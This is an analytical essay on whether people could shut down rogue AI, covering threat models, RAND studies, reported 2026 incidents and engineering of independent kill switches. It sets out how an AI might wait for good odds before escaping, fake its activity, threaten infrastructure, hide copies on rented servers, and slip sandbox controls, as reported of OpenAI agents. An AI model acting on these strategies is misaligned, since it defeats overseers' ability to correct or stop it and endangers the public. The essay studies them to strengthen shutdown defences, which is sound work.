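In all of these experiments the models resisted where the experimenters could see them, which an AI waiting for a better opportunity would avoid doing. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares the AIs in his scenario to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks on the government until it sees a chance to band together and win. In the meantime the AIs do useful work, so people run more of them and give them more responsibility. He expects scattered incidents along the way but doubts that they would make the whole world stop using AI.

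A simple calculation shows when patience pays. Let B be the value to an AI of carrying on under human control, V the value of escaping that control, and p the chance that an attempt to escape succeeds. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, because people shut the AI down, then trying now is better than carrying on only when

pV > B, or p > B/V.

If carrying on is worth 60 to the AI, escape is worth 100 and a failed attempt is worth 0, the AI should wait until its chance of success is above 60 percent. A better shutdown switch lowers that chance, which delays the attempt but doesn't remove the reason for it.

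The same formula shows when waiting stops making sense. If a developer is about to replace a model with one that has different goals, the model has little to gain from behaving well, so its B is small. It might try to escape even at poor odds, and people would probably catch it. Because developers replace their models often, waiting a long time makes sense only for an AI that expects its successors to share its goals, or one that can pass something on to them.

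Waiting also lets many AIs act together. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, points out that developers can tighten their controls after each case if systems misbehave one at a time. If many misbehave at once, they are more likely to succeed before anyone responds. The six-rung ladder that Colgan and colleagues describe is similarly vulnerable to coordinated attack. If each rung independently failed one time in ten, all six would fail together one time in a million, but that figure means little if an AI can work on disabling all six and wait to act until they have all failed.

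This part of the argument is hard to test. A safe AI and a patient one would both behave well, so researchers can't tell them apart by a clean record. A failed attempt doesn't refute the argument either, because its defenders can reply that the AI wasn't capable enough to wait. Researchers can at least test for the abilities that waiting requires, such as recognizing a test, hiding plans from monitors and secretly coordinating with other copies. Real incidents also provide some evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI could still stop them, which suggests they weren't waiting until they could avoid being shut down.

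Many losses of control may involve no adversary. Gruetzemacher separates accidental cases, for which he recommends automated circuit breakers, from adversarial ones, which call for escalating measures. The argument that an AI would wait until it could defeat a shutdown gives no reason to distrust a circuit breaker in an accident, because a malfunctioning program that isn't trying to survive won't have prepared for it. Operators can also rehearse a shutdown to learn whether the breakers open, although they can't rehearse a contest with a determined opponent.

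### Three ways to defeat a shutdown

AIs could prevent a shutdown by keeping people from learning that they needed one. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might find security holes in a company's servers and fake their own activity, so that staff would see them working on profitable projects while the AIs used the server farm as a base. The shutdown switches would still work, but staff would have no reason to use them. To sustain the deception, the AIs would have to keep electricity use, bills and finished work consistent with the faked activity, and a single accurate reading from a meter outside their control could expose them.

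People might instead discover the problem and order a shutdown, but the machines could keep running because the AI controls software on the shutdown path or has leverage over someone who has to act. Karnofsky imagines threats against political leaders and the chief executives of companies that run large numbers of AIs. *Safety Cases* describes a "strike", in which AI systems that work in hospitals, power grids or food supply privately threaten to disable them unless developers help the systems copy themselves to outside computers. Such threats work best when the decision rests with a few people, and less well if a technician on site has standing authority to open the breakers.

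Finally, a shutdown order could succeed at one site while copies of the AI kept running at others. Developers create some of these copies themselves. They run commercial models in several data centers at once so that a single failure, such as a power cut, doesn't bring down the service. The same redundancy keeps a model running when one building is deliberately shut down.

An AI could also run at sites its developer didn't know about. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs use deception, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property for them. Because people would legally own the property, the authorities could find it very hard to tell what it was for. He thinks a relatively modest amount of this property could house a huge population of AIs.

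### Why a finished model needs so little hardware

That claim rests on the difference between training a model and running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, and each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

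training = 6ND

running = 2N per token

training ÷ running = 3D tokens.

The computing that trained the model could therefore process three times as many tokens in use as the training text contained. If the training text had 15 trillion tokens, that would be 45 trillion tokens of use. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion in a year, so the same computing could run roughly 28,500 copies nonstop for a year. Real systems lose some of this capacity to inefficiency and to reading long documents.

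Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He works from an earlier report by Cotra on the computing that such a system might need. His figure is around ten thousand times larger than the previous one because the two estimates start from very different assumptions about the model, and neither is a forecast of how many copies a rogue AI could run.

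How easily an AI could hide depends largely on the smallest site that can run one copy of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one server with eight recent GPUs. A model that needed a data center campus for training could therefore run in a rented room.

Somani and colleagues list autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have already identified in advanced models. But keeping a copy running is harder than making one. The AI needs hardware, which it must pay for or break into unnoticed, and a way to recover when defenders remove the copy. METR also distinguished starting a rogue deployment from making it robust. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment didn't test whether copies could last, because the models copied weights in a staged environment and no defenders hunted for the copies afterward.

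### What would be left against a dispersed AI

If copies of the AI spread around the world, a government would need measures with global reach. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND's Michael Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, and he assumed an AI dangerous enough to justify enormous collateral damage.

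The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The military would detonate nuclear warheads in space to send damaging voltages through electronics on the ground. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per meter, a pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing sites may well have such shielding. Each detonation also produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

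Even a technically successful pulse could leave people worse off than the AI. It would cripple the power and communications they need to fight back, and other nuclear states could mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer concludes the pulse may not be a viable option. If the authorities know which sites to hit, he thinks they would do better to cut the power to those sites.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and to separate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

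- The largest network carriers could withdraw the routes that direct traffic. Nearly all of them would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
- Governments could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Only 12 organizations operate them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the more tractable method. Stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
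- Workers could physically disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables that carry the traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

Any of these would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and delete its copies while coordinating without the internet, which hospitals, banks and utilities also depend on.

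Vermeer's last option is to release specialized AI tools against the rogue system. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. He judges these tools relatively more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative. A hunter restricted enough to stay under human control might lose to a rogue AI that has no such restrictions. But defenders could run the hunter on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to rely on whatever capacity it could find on machines it had broken into.

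Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a globally dispersed AI, so governments should coordinate their plans beforehand and concentrate on prevention. His conclusion applies to a very late stage, when an AI can survive without human maintainers. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon that could happen. An AI that dispersed earlier would still need people to maintain it.

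### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts. They first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

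Much of the difficulty arose because participants didn't know who was attacking. Those who suspected China of the attack wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but an attack by a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw no way to do both. In all four runs, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected systems, and they wanted a way to pick out the riskiest ones. They lacked that, a good idea of which infrastructure to unplug first, a response plan, and an effective way to attack the AI. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate.

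They did identify steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. The scenario stipulated that the agents had spread, so it is not evidence that real agents could. It is better evidence about the government's ability to respond, because people with relevant experience wanted a selective shutdown and found that they had neither the information nor the mechanisms to order one.

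### Undemonstrated abilities and partial shutdowns

For the whole argument to hold, an AI would have to conceal its intentions for a long time, prepare without leaving traces that people recognized, and either disable controls that belong to several owners or survive on hardware those owners couldn't find. Experiments so far have shown parts of this under artificial conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest. Here, a test in which a model tampers with a script doesn't show that the model could deceive a utility, a cloud provider and a building operator for a year.

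The argument also tends to treat a shutdown as a failure unless it reaches every copy. Karnofsky concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious too early, people could drastically reduce their numbers by attacking or shutting down the few areas where most of the servers are, so the AIs in his scenario need a protected base before they act.

If known sites held 95 percent of an AI's computing capacity, closing them would reduce 28,500 copies to about 1,400. The remaining copies would do research more slowly and have less capacity for attacks. They would also struggle to train a more capable successor, because large training runs need many GPUs with fast connections between them. A partial shutdown would do much less against a threat that needs only a few copies, such as blackmail with information the AI already holds.

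The surviving copies might also regain their lost capacity. If they could double it every month, they would recover from a 95 percent loss in a little over four months. In that time people could search for the remaining copies, repair the security holes that let them spread and replace passwords, unless the shutdown had also disabled the tools they needed. Acting early helps because an AI with two hidden sites is much easier to remove than one with two thousand.

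## The case that people could shut AI down but would not

On the third view of the backstop, a shutdown can fail even if the AI never interferes with it. Operators would be able to cut the power, but nobody would give the order because people had come to rely on AI too heavily. *Can we just pull the plug?* applies this argument to company revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case about whole societies.

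"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI could permanently strip people of influence without any sudden jump in ability and without any AI seeking power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, and staff offices and armies. As AI takes over these roles, these institutions need people less, and people have less influence over them. These mechanisms help explain why people might leave a working off switch alone, though the paper isn't about off switches.

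Kulveit and colleagues also discuss an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in which companies automate their operations and prefer to trade with other automated companies because it is faster. Eventually these firms can do without human workers and customers, and they begin to cause harm. People never agree on when to slow the process down or shut it down.

### Why people might leave a working switch alone

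Turning off an AI also turns off the income and services it provides. At first, a shutdown would reduce only the developer's sales. Later, it could stop a hospital's scheduling or a bank's payments, and the people who depend on those services would object as strongly as the shareholders. Governments might hesitate too. Kulveit and colleagues expect that some may come to depend mainly on taxes from AI profits, so closing the data centers would cut their revenue. The companies with the most to lose from a shutdown could also spend part of their profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which would give them more influence over the officials who could order one.

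Competition discourages a company or country from shutting down its AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues think a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose out to rivals that let AI decide, and they expect states to face the same pressure. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A company or country that stops alone bears the full loss while its rivals keep running similar systems, so stopping may not even remove the danger.

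People may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call the early stage "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it, so skills can decline before the AI is ready. A hospital that had used an AI scheduling system for a month could switch it off and ask its previous schedulers to come back. After ten years, it would have to train new ones while patients waited.

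The evidence of danger may never look strong enough to justify shutting AI down, and there might be no particular moment when someone should have done it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, treats gradual loss of control as the combined effect of many AI systems, with no single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy could look prosperous by the usual measures while people's share of its decisions shrank.

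Sudden incidents can be ambiguous too. After a security incident on July 5, 2026, OpenAI blocked the known problem and resumed its cybersecurity tests before it understood the wider implications. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had dismissed some automated flags on flawed training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers had to choose between acting on an uncertain warning and continuing work that people wanted done, which is the choice people would face, on a larger scale, when deciding whether to shut down an AI.

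*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies a weakness in the argument. Such scenarios assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Whether people would interrupt it is the question in dispute, so the assumption needs its own support. Kulveit and colleagues offer some by arguing that limits on AI usually sacrifice something valuable, and that the more a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. They therefore expect limits to work mostly as stopgaps, although they believe that people can still intervene today.

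### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to separate these pressures. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that stopping would avoid if it is, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

pL > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose a real emergency would cause $100 billion of damage and a shutdown would prevent all of it. The table shows how sure the operator has to be that an emergency is real to justify a shutdown, as more people come to depend on the system. The dollar figures are invented.

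| What the shutdown interrupts | Cost of stopping | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A research project | $100 million | 0.1% |
| A popular product | $1 billion | 1% |
| The daily work of many companies | $10 billion | 10% |
| Payments, hospitals and power supply | $60 billion | 60% |

The danger is the same in every row, but stopping the payment system would require far stronger evidence than stopping a research project. If a shutdown cost more than $100 billion, even certainty about the danger wouldn't justify it.

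Real alarms rarely provide much certainty. Suppose that an emergency happens on one day in 1,000, and that a monitor raises the alarm on 90 percent of those days but also, by mistake, on 1 percent of ordinary days. When the alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

p = (0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

An operator should act on this alarm if stopping costs $1 billion but not if it costs $10 billion. The monitor would also produce three or four false alarms a year, so staff would mostly see it as a nuisance.

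Whoever decides whether to shut an AI down may bear most of the cost of stopping but little of the cost of a disaster. Suppose stopping would cost $10 billion, including $8 billion for the company, while a disaster would cost $100 billion, including only $10 billion for the company. Stopping is worthwhile for society if the probability of disaster is above 10 percent, but it saves the company money only if that probability is above 80 percent. Competition raises these thresholds further. If there is an even chance that a rival's AI would cause the same disaster anyway, a company that stops alone prevents only $50 billion in losses on average, and society's threshold doubles to 20 percent.

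Short stops are much easier to justify. If a ten-day shutdown costs $10 billion and the cost builds up evenly, one hour costs about $42 million. An hour's pause is then worthwhile at a probability of 0.04 percent, if it gives staff enough time to check whether the alarm is real and, if so, prevent the damage. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alarms follows this logic, because staff can pause an activity without first proving the danger. The rule would be harder to apply to a service that takes days to restart, because even a brief stop would be expensive.

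Shutting AI down can be rational even when people depend on it. Systems that do more work can usually also do more damage, so the loss L may grow along with the shutdown cost C, and if both double, the threshold stays the same. For the worst outcomes, the cost hardly matters. If someone valued the survival of humanity at $10,000 trillion, a shutdown costing $1 trillion would be worthwhile at a 0.01 percent chance of extinction. If the people in charge still refused, it would be because they doubted the danger, expected others to suffer most of the loss, or thought the shutdown would fail. The case that people would not act depends on these beliefs and incentives at least as much as on the cost of shutdown.

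### What the companies stopped in 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026 without a government order. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

OpenAI announced the first large pause in August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It says OpenAI also halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted these runs case by case as it secured them. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time, and restarted on August 28 according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

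Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI bore the direct cost, which it described as great, and its research was delayed. It also has a lasting expense, because its new monitoring uses about 20 units of computing for every 100 the monitored models use. Customers kept their existing products but may have waited longer for new ones.

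The next pause was broader but shorter. On September 20, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to get outside its simulated internet, and OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its most advanced models. It resumed both on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until October 23.

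Some of OpenAI's AI systems kept working through the September pause. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that it had assigned teams of agents, running on its most cyber-capable models, to look for ways out of its research systems. OpenAI had kept a few connections to services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, cut off live internet access during training and reserved computing power for further tests. It again paid for the delay and the extra work, and the coverage mentions no interruption to its public products. OpenAI also decided for itself when its defenses were good enough to resume training.

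OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI gave up potential sales, but an unreleased model is one of the easiest things for a company to stop because nobody has to replace a system already in use.

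After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also suspended its riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. By August 31, both kinds of evaluation and most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained closed. Anthropic gives no start date for the halt. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the company began reviewing its test records on July 23. If the halt came after the review began, outside evaluations stopped for less than six weeks.

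The stoppage burdened Anthropic's developers and the outside organizations that test its models, while customers could keep using the released versions of Claude. Stopping the tests was also bad for safety, because they are one way to learn what a model might do.

An earlier Anthropic pause is better evidence that a company will act on a warning. In April, months before it disclosed any break-ins, the company froze all changes to the RL environments used in its main training for about a month, because its reviewers could no longer keep up with the flaws its monitors were finding. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and put them back only after fixing them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

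These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always prevents companies from stopping. Fortune reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and the company did so again the following month. But the decisions were relatively easy under the rule above. In most cases something had already gone wrong, so p was high, and the companies stopped research that few outsiders relied on, so C was low. No company had to give up its main income because of an alarm that might be false.

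The companies also kept expanding. OpenAI discussed its August pause in the newsletter *Pacing our model development*, where it also announced that it had joined a data center project of about eight gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio. The company expects the project to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. A town that depends on those jobs would have another reason to oppose a long shutdown.

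### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a safety policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). The change closely fits the argument about rivals, because Anthropic's willingness to stop now depended on how far behind they were.

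Yet Anthropic paused parts of its work in April and again in the summer, after withdrawing the promise. A company can suspend some training environments for a few weeks and keep its place in the market, but it might lose that place if it halted all development. We therefore can't infer from the summer pauses whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise. Unlike a voluntary pause, a promise also commits the company before it knows how much it would lose by stopping. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which outsiders can use to judge the company's progress.

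Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a way to slow down together. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. Coordination would reduce how much a company loses to its rivals by slowing down, and make it more likely that a stop removes the danger. It would not help a hospital or a bank that could no longer work without AI.

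### Halting a workforce or a public service

A training run is unusually easy to interrupt. Engineers can save its progress and continue later, as Anthropic did in February when it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. The delay mostly affects employees of the company that ordered the pause. AI that does work for other people is harder to interrupt, because invoices, patients and customers keep arriving while the machines are off.

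OpenAI came closer to halting an AI workforce when it suspended access to a model during an internal trial. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model, which was designed to work on tasks for long periods, failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI used those failures to build new tests. But only a limited group of its staff had been using the model, and they could presumably still do their jobs without it.

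Public services provide weaker evidence. When ChatGPT failed for many users in February 2026, Dataquest's *ChatGPT outage resolved as OpenAI stabilises global services* (2026) noted how much businesses and students relied on it. An accidental outage is a poor model of a deliberate shutdown, however, since everyone expects the company to restore service as fast as it can. OpenAI has also restored older models that it had withdrawn, including GPT-4o, even though users had a newer model available. Particle.news' *OpenAI Reinstates Legacy Models and Caps GPT-5 Thinking* describes the decision as an attempt to balance users' preferences with technical limits. A company that shut down a popular model over a disputed danger would probably face much stronger pressure if its users had no replacement.

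Preparation can lower the cost of stopping, however. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to run its schedules by hand, and a bank could keep a simpler payment program ready. If such measures cut the cost in the last row of the table from $60 billion to $10 billion, operators could justify a shutdown at a probability of 10 percent instead of 60. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Those figures would help show where dependence is growing, but an organization would learn more about its own costs by switching its AI off for a day.

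## The case for a shutdown path that AI cannot reach

A hospital that has kept its schedulers in practice can cope without its AI, but it still needs a working switch to turn the AI off. The fourth view of the backstop treats this as an engineering problem. On this view, success depends on whether people build a shutdown path from parts that the AI can't reach, as engineers have long done for chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Owning the machines doesn't guarantee a working switch, and a capable AI isn't certain to disable one.

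### Separate systems for running a plant and stopping it

In an oil refinery, a control system adjusts valves and heaters to keep temperature and pressure where the operators want them. A second system closes the fuel valve and stops the plant if a reading passes a fixed limit. Engineers normally give the second system its own sensors, computer and valves, because the control system may be the cause of the emergency. If a broken thermometer leads the control computer to overheat a tank, a shutdown system that relies on the same thermometer won't react.

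Engineers also design the shutdown system so that its own failure stops the plant. Electric power or compressed air holds the emergency valve open against a spring, and if a wire breaks or the computer fails, the spring closes the valve. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop when the power fails. Data center engineers, by contrast, mostly try to keep the machines running when something breaks, using batteries, generators and automatic job recovery.

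Separation can also be incomplete. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers themselves with malware that researchers named Triton. The controllers have a physical key that blocks reprogramming in its normal position, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. The intruders' code caused a fault, the controllers shut the plant down as designed, and engineers found the malware while looking for the cause.

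### The arithmetic of shared parts

Suppose a data center has two channels for stopping a rack. Let p be the probability that a channel fails when someone needs it, and let β (beta) be the fraction of those failures whose cause disables both channels. The probability that both fail is roughly

((1−β)p)² + βp.

The squared term covers coincidences, in which each channel fails for its own reason, and the other term covers common-cause failures. If each channel fails one time in a hundred (p = 0.01), the results are as follows.

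| β | Coincidence | Common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
| 0.01 | 0.000098 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 (about 1 in 5,000) |
| 0.1 | 0.000081 | 0.001 | 0.0011 (about 1 in 900) |
| 0.5 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 0.0050 (about 1 in 200) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 (1 in 100) |

When the channels share a tenth of their causes of failure, they are about eleven times as likely to fail together as when they share none. At β = 0.1, using better equipment to halve p only lowers the probability of joint failure from 0.0011 to about 0.0005, while cutting β to 0.01 lowers it to 0.0002. At the original β and p, adding a third channel with the same shared weakness can't bring it below βp, or 0.001.

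Even p is hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a channel fails less than one time in a hundred, an operator needs about 300 successful drills in a row, which would take 25 years at one a month. Testing racks separately is faster but may never test the parts that the whole building shares.

The formula describes accidental failures, and an adversary makes losing both channels more likely. When parts break by chance, staff usually repair one before the next fails. An intruder can look for a part that both channels share, or disable the channels one after another and wait. Suppose both channels depend on a login server that fails by accident once in a thousand attempts. If an intruder has a one-in-five chance of taking over that server, the chance of losing both channels is also one in five, however well they performed in drills.

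Two login servers would reduce that to one in 25, but only if breaking into one didn't help the intruder break into the other. If they run the same software, a single flaw may open both. A spare copy protects against wear and accidents, but protection against an intruder requires a different kind of component. A breaker that a person opens by hand is valuable because no software flaw affects it.

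OpenAI adopts the same principle in its technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face. It calls for overlapping, independent controls and warns that models may attack the control environment itself. OpenAI is giving its riskier research jobs two layers of network isolation, one around the virtual machine that runs a model's code and another in the cluster's infrastructure. It also wants to prevent a compromised job from changing its own network limits.

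### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Nobody had attacked them. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, published an account the next day that traces how one mistake disabled several safeguards:

1. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centers, disconnected all of it. An audit program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.
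2. Facebook's domain name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, withdrew their own routes from the internet. Engineers had programmed them to do this whenever they lost contact with the data centers. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them.
3. Engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the normal network, and the out-of-band network was down too. The loss of domain names also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault.
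4. The company sent engineers to the sites. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers inside were hard to modify even for someone standing next to them, so the security procedures cost more time.

The New York Times reported that some employees couldn't enter company buildings because their badges had stopped working. Janardhan's account doesn't mention badges and attributes the delay at the data centers to their strict access procedures. The two accounts may describe different buildings. In either case, security measures delayed people who needed to get in.

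Facebook's engineers were trying to restore a service, but they would have faced the same obstacles if they had been trying to shut one down. The data centers still had electricity, though their power use fell by tens of megawatts as their workload dropped, and for hours Facebook couldn't send commands to the machines. An operator with an administrator's login, an out-of-band network and a technician on call might think it has three separate ways to shut down its machines, but all three can depend on the same network.

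Facebook had regularly practiced losing a service, a data center or a whole region, and Janardhan credited those exercises with helping staff restore its systems without overloading them. But the company had never practiced losing the backbone.

OpenAI had a related failure in December 2024. According to the software developer Simon Willison's summary of the company's post-mortem, a new monitoring service overloaded the programs that control most of OpenAI's large Kubernetes clusters. In Kubernetes, the machines that do the work can largely carry on without those programs, at least until they need to look up each other's addresses. The service had therefore cut off control of the clusters without automatically stopping their jobs.

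### Wires, keys and drills

The simplest way to lower β is to take the computers out of the shutdown path. In a hard-wired disconnection, a button on the wall connects directly to the coil that trips a breaker. Many computer rooms already have such a button, mainly for fires. An AI that controlled the head nodes, the management network and the building system couldn't stop the button from working. If someone also has to reset the breaker by hand, the AI couldn't restore the power either. Factory electricians also padlock an open breaker so that nobody can close it while they work on the line.

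An accidental bump or a disgruntled employee can trigger these switches and stop a hall full of customers' work, and a button for the whole room can't shut down just one model. Managers therefore have good reasons to add remote control or extra approvals, but each addition may put a shared component back into the shutdown path. A hard-wired button is also useless if nobody is there to press it, or if the AI has convinced the person beside it that nothing is wrong.

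Facebook's experience suggests what a manual procedure would need to include:

- printed site plans and breaker labels, because the online versions may be unreachable
- mechanical keys for any door that otherwise depends on a badge server
- radios or phones that don't use the company's network
- someone on every shift with standing authority to open the breakers
- a meter outside the cluster's control, to confirm that the racks have stopped drawing power.

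All of this costs little compared with a data center, and a company can test it by holding a drill with its own network switched off. But the drill tests only for accidents. To look for weaknesses that an opponent would use, the company should also have people attack the shutdown path on purpose, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring system. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking that system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

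### Measures for governments

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI at many sites at once. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list measures for a coordinated halt and grade how ready each one is. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that a measure still needs significant effort, and "low" that it lacks even a working prototype. They describe the grades as preliminary. The measures most relevant to a shutdown path are these:

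| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centers, periodically or continuously | High |
| Controls at the data center, such as chip kill switches or limits on connections between chips | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centers | Medium |
| Chips that can prove their location | Low |
| Limits enforced by mechanisms inside the chip | Low |
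| Limits enforced by software | Low |

Measures that people can carry out at a known building score best. Controls inside the chip would be harder for a data center's owner to avoid, but they score low and still have to be developed. Software controls also score low, and Barnett and colleagues note that they may be easier to subvert. A measure can score high even if governments would not agree to it or could not enforce it.

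In an emergency, someone would first have to find the hardware running the AI. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI by its internet address. They would slow its spread with identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and sites where people hire freelancers. They consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is still confined to data centers, but are unsure whether it is feasible once the AI has spread to personal computers. The engineering case therefore depends heavily on the AI still being confined to data centers.

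Gruetzemacher applies the idea of unreachable switches to infrastructure in general. He argues that people don't have to outwit a superintelligent system if their defenses rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. His examples include rapid, human-controlled physical shutdown of energy infrastructure, and autonomous machines whose hardware prevents them from acting without cryptographic authorization. He builds on RAND work on defenses that would leave an AI with mainly risky methods of attack, such as persuading people, who may refuse or report a strange request.

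His plan also calls for removing the threat before restoring power. Restoring power first would recreate the conditions in which control failed, and an AI might have left dormant copies behind. Because the cleanup could mean a long outage, he recommends investing in backup supplies of food, medicine and power. Officials who expect manageable harm from a shutdown are more likely to authorize one. That might deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but only if the AI plans ahead and believes the preparations are real.

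### Chips that need permission to run

At a conference in 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for building safety features into hardware. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* quotes his complaint that most safety work is in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". Ho wanted to be sure that people have this ability, though he didn't claim they had lost it. He proposed kill switches in AI clusters, sensors for abnormal behavior and protected execution paths in the chips.

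The chip operating licence that the Center for a New American Security proposed would make the chip fail safe, like the refinery valve that closes when it loses power, so nobody would have to reach the chip to turn it off.

Shorter authorizations let the regulator stop chips faster, but they also make accidental shutdowns more likely. If authorizations last 30 days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, chips will shut down gradually over the 30 days after the regulator stops renewing them, half of them in the first 15. One-hour authorizations would stop every chip within an hour, but a licensing service outage of more than an hour would also stop every chip, including those that run hospitals.

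Legislation has so far been narrower. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. It was meant to catch smuggling, chiefly to China. As introduced, it wouldn't require a chip to hold a licence to run.

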